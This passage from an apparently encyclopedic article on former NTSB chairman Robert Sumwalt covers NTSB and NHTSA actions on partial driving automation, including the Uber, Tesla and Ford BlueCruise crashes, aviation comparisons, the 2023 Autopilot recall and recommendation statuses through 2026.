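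Sumwalt wanted safety self-assessments to be mandatory for test vehicles. NHTSA's guidance invited developers to report on 12 aspects of safety, including how their systems detect objects and how people interact with them. Developers did not have to submit a report, and NHTSA did not have to approve it. Sumwalt said that 16 developers out of perhaps 80 had submitted one. Uber had sent its report only after the Tempe crash, and some reports looked like marketing brochures. The board wanted NHTSA to require these reports and to judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including ways to monitor the operator. Sumwalt told the senators that companies in a rush to market would not assess themselves objectively.

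In his written testimony, Sumwalt partly acknowledged a weakness in the proposal by accepting that a standard "vision test" for an automated driving system was difficult to devise. NHTSA would therefore have to judge many plans without agreed measures, and a company could still write a good plan and follow it badly. Even so, a mandatory review would have given the regulator a chance to ask Uber how it meant to keep a lone operator attentive.

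Sumwalt considered Level 2 systems as great a concern and a more immediate one, because the public was already using them. The five other manufacturers had described the steps they were taking in response to H-17-41 and H-17-42. Tesla never officially answered H-17-42. On H-17-41, Tesla told investigators that design-domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where conditions are acceptable.

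Tesla's position follows from the driver's responsibility for supervising a Level 2 car, but it leaves the decision to a person who may already trust the system too much, and Tesla itself had told owners which roads were unsuitable. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot had crashed in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver in circumstances very similar to those at Williston. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Edward Markey described videos that taught drivers to fool Autopilot by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel. Asked about Tesla's reply, Sumwalt then said that the board was "extremely disappointed" and repeated that something on the wheel did not show that a driver was engaged. Pressed on what the board would do about Tesla, he said that it could not force anyone to act, but that Congress could step in.

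NHTSA had also turned the board down, replying to H-17-38 that it had no current plans to develop a method for verifying the safeguards. It said it would use its powers if it found a pattern of safety defects or learned that a system had not performed as designed. In his testimony, Sumwalt called this position "reactive, rather than proactive" and "misguided". James Owens, NHTSA's acting administrator, told the senators that driver-assistance technology was already improving safety and that setting standards too early might hold back innovation. He added that NHTSA could order a recall even where no standard existed.

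The Williston crash had exposed a gap in that approach. NHTSA had investigated it and found no evidence of a defect, but a system without a defect can still make misuse easy. Owens told the hearing that NHTSA could potentially act if the public misunderstood equipment so badly that significant misuse followed. In principle that could cover Autopilot, but NHTSA would normally need evidence of the misuse first, and Sumwalt wanted it to check the safeguards before people were hurt.

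### Mountain View, California

Five days after Herzberg's death, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X on Autopilot along a highway in Mountain View. The car steered left into the gore, the paved area that separates the main lanes from an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. He died in hospital. An earlier crash had damaged the attenuator, a device in front of the barrier that absorbs the force of an impact, and the state had not repaired it.

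According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the SUV into the gore area because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not respond. A game on his phone had probably distracted him, and he relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his engagement contributed to the crash. The board included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause, whereas at Williston it had listed the system's design only as a contributing factor.

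Beene and Levin (2020) reported in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB* that Huang's car had veered towards the same barrier before. This suggests that experience alone will not teach owners to watch the system. A driver who has corrected an error once may assume he can always do so, or may forget about it.

At the meeting on 25 February 2020, Sumwalt said it was time to stop enabling drivers of partly automated cars "to pretend that they have driverless cars". He criticised Apple for having no policy on distracted driving, and recalled that the board had asked the technology industry in 2011 to develop automatic protections against using devices at the wheel. He urged Tesla to keep improving Autopilot, and NHTSA to "fulfill its oversight responsibility". NHTSA replied that it would review the report, and that drivers of every vehicle on sale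 had to remain in control at all times. Tesla did not comment that day, but had previously said that it now warned inattentive drivers more often and that its research showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it.

Beene and Levin also wrote that Tesla and government agencies had not responded to the recommendations from the earlier crash. This was too sweeping, since NHTSA had replied to one of them, H-17-38, and Sumwalt had quoted the reply in his Senate testimony three months earlier.

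### Comparisons with aviation

Sumwalt's testimony in November 2019 did not mention his years as a pilot or his research on monitoring. At the hearing, Senator Tom Udall asked whether, after the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX, Sumwalt trusted makers of automated vehicles to stop deploying them if they found a safety problem. Sumwalt answered only that the testing of automated vehicles needed oversight. He connected aviation and highway safety later, in a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell. He wrote that people are prone to error in tasks that need sustained vigilance, and that "recent high-profile events in highway and aviation" had brought such problems to light.

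His fullest comparison, on how companies manage risk, was in an interview with Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving vehicles, published in June 2021 as his time on the board was ending. He said airlines had set a high standard by using SMS to anticipate and reduce their risks. He pointed out that US airlines had carried six billion passengers between the fatal crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in February 2009 and the next passenger death in 2018. He had earlier used the Colgan crash as an example of poor monitoring.

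The airlines' record is impressive, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from safety management systems. The FAA did not require airlines to have them in place until 2018, although many had started earlier, and training and aircraft equipment changed in the same years.

Aurora had an interest in the subject because it had bought Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB had recently closed its recommendation to that unit with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which only five other highway recommendations had received since 2010. Sumwalt credited the unit with setting up an SMS and promoting the idea to the rest of the industry. In May 2019 Uber had told the NTSB it expected full implementation to take four to five years, so the rating came well before that period ended. The rating is good evidence of Uber's effort and cooperation, but weaker evidence of how well the system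 would work over time.

Other likenesses between his two careers are inferences. Uber's decision to remove the second operator, for instance, looks like taking the pilot monitoring out of a cockpit. The comparison is useful mainly because the people supervising the automation had such different support:

| | Airline crew | Uber's operator in Tempe | Tesla owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | Professional training and repeated checks | About three weeks, with written and driving tests | An ordinary licence and the owner's manual |
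| **Second person** | Another pilot, with a duty to monitor | None after autumn 2017 | None required |
| **Outside supervision** | Airline and FAA | Employer, which supervised poorly | Mainly the car's own warnings |

Uber could retrain its operators and rewrite their procedures much as an airline does, and it did so after the Tempe crash. Tesla owners can't be brought back for simulator training every year, so the remedy has to be in the car. Recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42 are consistent with this, and they go further towards redesign than the training programme Sumwalt had helped to build at US Airways. Drivers may also have less time than pilots to notice a problem. Herzberg was visible to the Uber car's sensors for less than six seconds, while a crew that misses the start of a descent at cruise altitude may have minutes to notice.

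In its work on the 737 MAX, the board again questioned whether people would step in as reliably as a system's designers expected. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it quickly, but its simulator tests had not reproduced the many alerts that the sensor failure would set off at once. In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA have Boeing re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond and account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. The MAX crews had to deal with too many warnings, unlike Brown and Huang, who had too little to keep them watching.

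Others at the NTSB also applied aviation's experience to cars. Sumwalt's predecessor as chairman, Christopher Hart, who was also a pilot, had drawn similar lessons from cockpit automation. The staff used aviation research too. To support its statement that people monitor automation poorly, the Williston report cites, among other research, a 1993 paper by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues from an aviation psychology journal. Jennifer Homendy, a board member with no flying background who had worked on railways and pipelines as a congressional aide, was at least as critical of NHTSA as Sumwalt was at the Mountain View meeting. She objected to the agency's talk of limiting regulation to make cars cheaper, and said that an agency with "safety" in its name should not even consider lowering the bar.

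## Work after the board, and what became of its recommendations, 2021–2026

Sumwalt retired from the NTSB on 30 June 2021. He had gone to 36 accident sites for the board, according to O'Connor's *NTSB Chairman Robert Sumwalt Retires*. Jennifer Homendy succeeded him as chair. Most of the board's recommendations on driving automation were still open, including those to Tesla.

### The safety centre at Embry-Riddle

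In January 2022 Sumwalt became executive director of a new aviation safety centre at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. He had earned a master's degree there in 2014 while working full-time at the NTSB. In Embry-Riddle's *The Next Generation of Aviation Safety*, he recalled taking a class in accident investigation without telling anyone what his job was.

The centre carries out research, supports the university's safety degrees and develops courses for working professionals. Its subjects include drones, safety management systems and how people work with machines. Soon after it opened, it had sent seven research proposals to the FAA and an industry partner. Sumwalt said he wanted its research to be independent and to "let the results fall out wherever they are".

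The centre is now called the Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety. Embry-Riddle's article on the launch does not identify the centre's funders, but the name alone is a reason to look for bias when Sumwalt comments on accidents involving Boeing aircraft. He was already running the centre under Boeing's name when he wrote his 2023 column on Asiana flight 214, which shows little sign of bias. In it he criticised the company's manuals and repeated his case for redesigning the autothrottle.

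Embry-Riddle's *Robert Llewellyn Sumwalt* still listed him as executive director in July 2026. He was also still writing the "Impact" column for the magazine BCA in January 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Robert L. Sumwalt*. In July 2024, the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Robert Sumwalt* listed him as a member of its board and a transportation safety analyst for CBS News.

Sumwalt's most detailed later comments on monitoring are in his Asiana column. Four years after the crash, when 777 pilots were widely discussing the autothrottle trap, he rode in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777. He asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD mode, and the captain gave the wrong answer. One captain's answer is weak evidence about other pilots, but it supports Sumwalt's view that publicity and training could not replace a change to the aircraft.

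He also criticised Asiana for discouraging manual flying. He wrote for Informa Markets that an instructor had told investigators that flying by hand was a "big scare for everybody", and that the airline's pilots used automatic landing on nearly 20 percent of their 777 flights. At Sumwalt's own airline, crews had used automatic landing only in poor visibility. He supported the board's recommendation that Asiana have its pilots fly by hand more often.

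In January 2025 the centre's safety symposium included a talk with the same title as Sumwalt and colleagues' 2015 review of failures in pilot monitoring. The online listing does not name a speaker.

### Tesla and the Autopilot recall

Homendy took up the dispute with Tesla within months, writing to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, on 25 October 2021 (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). Tesla had still not responded to H-17-41 and H-17-42, the 2017 recommendations on where Level 2 systems can operate and how they monitor drivers. She also objected that Tesla was letting customers test "Full Self-Driving", a more capable system that drivers must still supervise, before it had fixed the weaknesses in Autopilot. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* quotes her as calling for "a system design change to ensure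 safety".

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation of 765,000 Teslas after 12 crashes in which cars on Autopilot hit parked police and fire vehicles. The crashes injured at least 17 people and killed one.

The investigation led to a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023, titled "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". Tesla sent the cars a software update. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the main changes were more checks on the driver when Autopilot's steering function is in use away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspension of the function for drivers who repeatedly fail to show they are supervising it.

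The recall showed that NHTSA could act against a system that made misuse likely, as its acting administrator had suggested in 2019. But it came more than seven years after the Williston crash and after many other crashes, which supports Sumwalt's complaint that NHTSA was "reactive". The recall also fell short of H-17-41, because drivers could still use Autopilot on roads outside its design domain.

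NHTSA was unsure that the update was enough. In April 2024 it closed the investigation and opened a review of the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists several questions for the review, including whether Autopilot's controls deal adequately with misuse and with use "in environments the system is not designed for". By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether drivers became more attentive.

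In 2025 NHTSA questioned messages in Tesla's cars that recommended partial automation when a driver might not be able to supervise it continuously. It also cited an August statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Tesla was promising fewer reminders although the board still wanted drivers monitored more closely.

NHTSA has since widened its scrutiny to include Full Self-Driving. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency moved one investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that typically precedes a recall. It had opened another in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations.

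### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA also began collecting data on these crashes. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or an airbag deployed.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) counted 2,439 crash reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Nine other makers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of most of its crashes through telematics, the wireless data its cars send to the company, while Ford had not designed its telematics to detect such crashes. Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of another when NTSB investigators called after a month. Tesla's large share therefore partly reflects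 better detection, and the figures cannot be used to determine whose system is more dangerous.

In October 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because the company had submitted many of them several months or more after the crash. The order also lets companies keep some details from the public. Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies can withhold whether the car was inside its operational design domain, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether H-17-41 was working.

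The order covers part of what the board asked for in 2017. The board had also recommended that cars record how their automation was operating before a crash. NHTSA planned to start work on a rule requiring this but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required similar recording in new models since July 2022.

The table gives the latest status of the main recommendations from Sumwalt's time as chairman. It draws on the 2026 crash report, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated 21 April 2026), and a March 2023 letter from the NTSB (2023).

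| Recommendation | Sent to | Request | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H-17-37, -39, -40** | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Define, record and report automation data | Closed, unacceptable action, superseded (March 2026) |
| **H-17-38** | NHTSA | Verify limits on where Level 2 systems operate | Open (April 2026); rated unacceptable in March 2023 |
| **H-17-41** | Six carmakers | Restrict systems to their intended conditions | Open, acceptable overall (April 2026) |
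| **H-17-42** | Six carmakers | Monitor drivers more effectively | Open, acceptable for five makers and unacceptable for one (March 2026) |
| **H-19-47, -48** | NHTSA | Require and evaluate safety self-assessments for test vehicles | Open, unacceptable (April 2026) |
| **H-19-49, -50** | Arizona | Require and review applications for testing | Open, awaiting response (April 2026) |
| **H-20-2** | NHTSA | Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects | Open, acceptable (April 2026) |
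| **H-20-3, -4** | NHTSA | Develop and require driver-monitoring standards | Closed, acceptable action, superseded (March 2026) |
| **H-20-7** | SAE International | Help to develop those standards | Closed, unacceptable, no response (March 2026) |

The NTSB did not name the carmaker with the unacceptable rating on recommendation H-17-42, though Tesla was the only carmaker that had not officially replied by 2021.

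NHTSA (2018) stressed the need to teach motorists what each level of automation can do and asked the board to close recommendation H-17-38 as acceptable, but the board kept it open. In 2026, the board found that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations, which suggests that teaching drivers what the system can and cannot do would not have prevented the crashes it studied.

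### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

On 31 March 2026 the board met to consider two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise. This Level 2 system allows hands-free driving on certain limited-access highways, but the driver must keep watching the road.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away. In both cases, a driver ahead had swerved round the obstruction moments earlier.

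Ford had programmed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs or bridges, but the owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current versions to react in such conditions, which left the driver to spot the danger.

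BlueCruise already had two of the safeguards the board had sought from other carmakers. Ford used maps to restrict hands-free driving to approved roads, and a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head. The crashes exposed weaknesses in how Ford used the camera.

In San Antonio, the driver was probably using the navigation screen. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road reset the timer.

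The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and had probably been using her phone. The system recorded her as looking at the windshield. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car and had a man look at a phone held there. The system classified him as looking at the road.

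The board found that both crashes happened because the drivers failed to respond, as they were distracted and relied too much on the automation. It also cited impairment as a cause in Philadelphia. It listed BlueCruise's inability to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's failure to tie the system properly to its speed controls as one in Philadelphia.

Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, set a stricter standard for driver monitoring. To earn a top rating, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. But he had already received two warnings in the 30 seconds before impact, the second with eight seconds left, so another might not have kept his eyes on the road.

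### What the board asked for in 2026

The board issued six recommendations, which the NTSB (2026) sent out on 14 April with a request for replies within 90 days:

- H-26-1 asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including their maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers involved.
- H-26-2 and H-26-3 ask NHTSA to require cars to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record what the automation was doing.
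- H-26-4 asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone.
- H-26-5 and H-26-6 ask Ford to improve its monitoring in the same ways, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding.

Ford pointed out that one of the drivers had been impaired and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA said it would review them and that it had three BlueCruise investigations under way.

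Homendy's board kept the central argument of Sumwalt's years, that people supervise reliable automation badly and that manufacturers and regulators must design for this. It again cited the 1993 aviation psychology paper used in the Williston report. In its 2023 letter, the board had applied the argument to lorries, telling their federal regulator not to assume that a licensed driver behind the wheel would take over when the automation failed. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said she avoids the lane-centring function in her own Subaru because "I will get distracted".

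Thomas Chapman, another board member, continued the criticism of NHTSA, accusing it of a "lack of leadership", according to Shepardson. In 2024, the agency had adopted a rule that will require automatic emergency braking in new cars, most of them from September 2029. The system, which would work even if the driver was not watching the road, must prevent the car from hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and must at least begin to brake at the speeds of the two Ford crashes.

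The board became more sceptical about the benefits of Level 2 (partial automation) systems. Sumwalt had thought that automated driving and collision avoidance could save many lives. Homendy still praised collision warnings and automatic braking, but said the evidence for partial automation was "not as promising". She cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found no reduction in crashes from adding Level 2 features. The study covered Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019, so it is limited evidence about the newest systems. But it weakens the argument that regulators should hold back because partial automation is already saving lives.

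In 2026 the board also went further than H-17-42, arguing that designs that keep the driver involved were a stronger approach than warnings against disengagement. One example is steering that the driver and the car share. It holds the lane less precisely, but research cited by the NTSB found that it keeps drivers more engaged. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

On 24 June 2026 the board opened an investigation of another Tesla crash, which had killed a woman inside her home in Katy, Texas, five days earlier. The driver told the authorities he had been using automated driving assistance. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026), Tesla's head of AI said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB said it would examine driver engagement and the automation's performance, and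 expected to publish its final report within 12 to 24 months.
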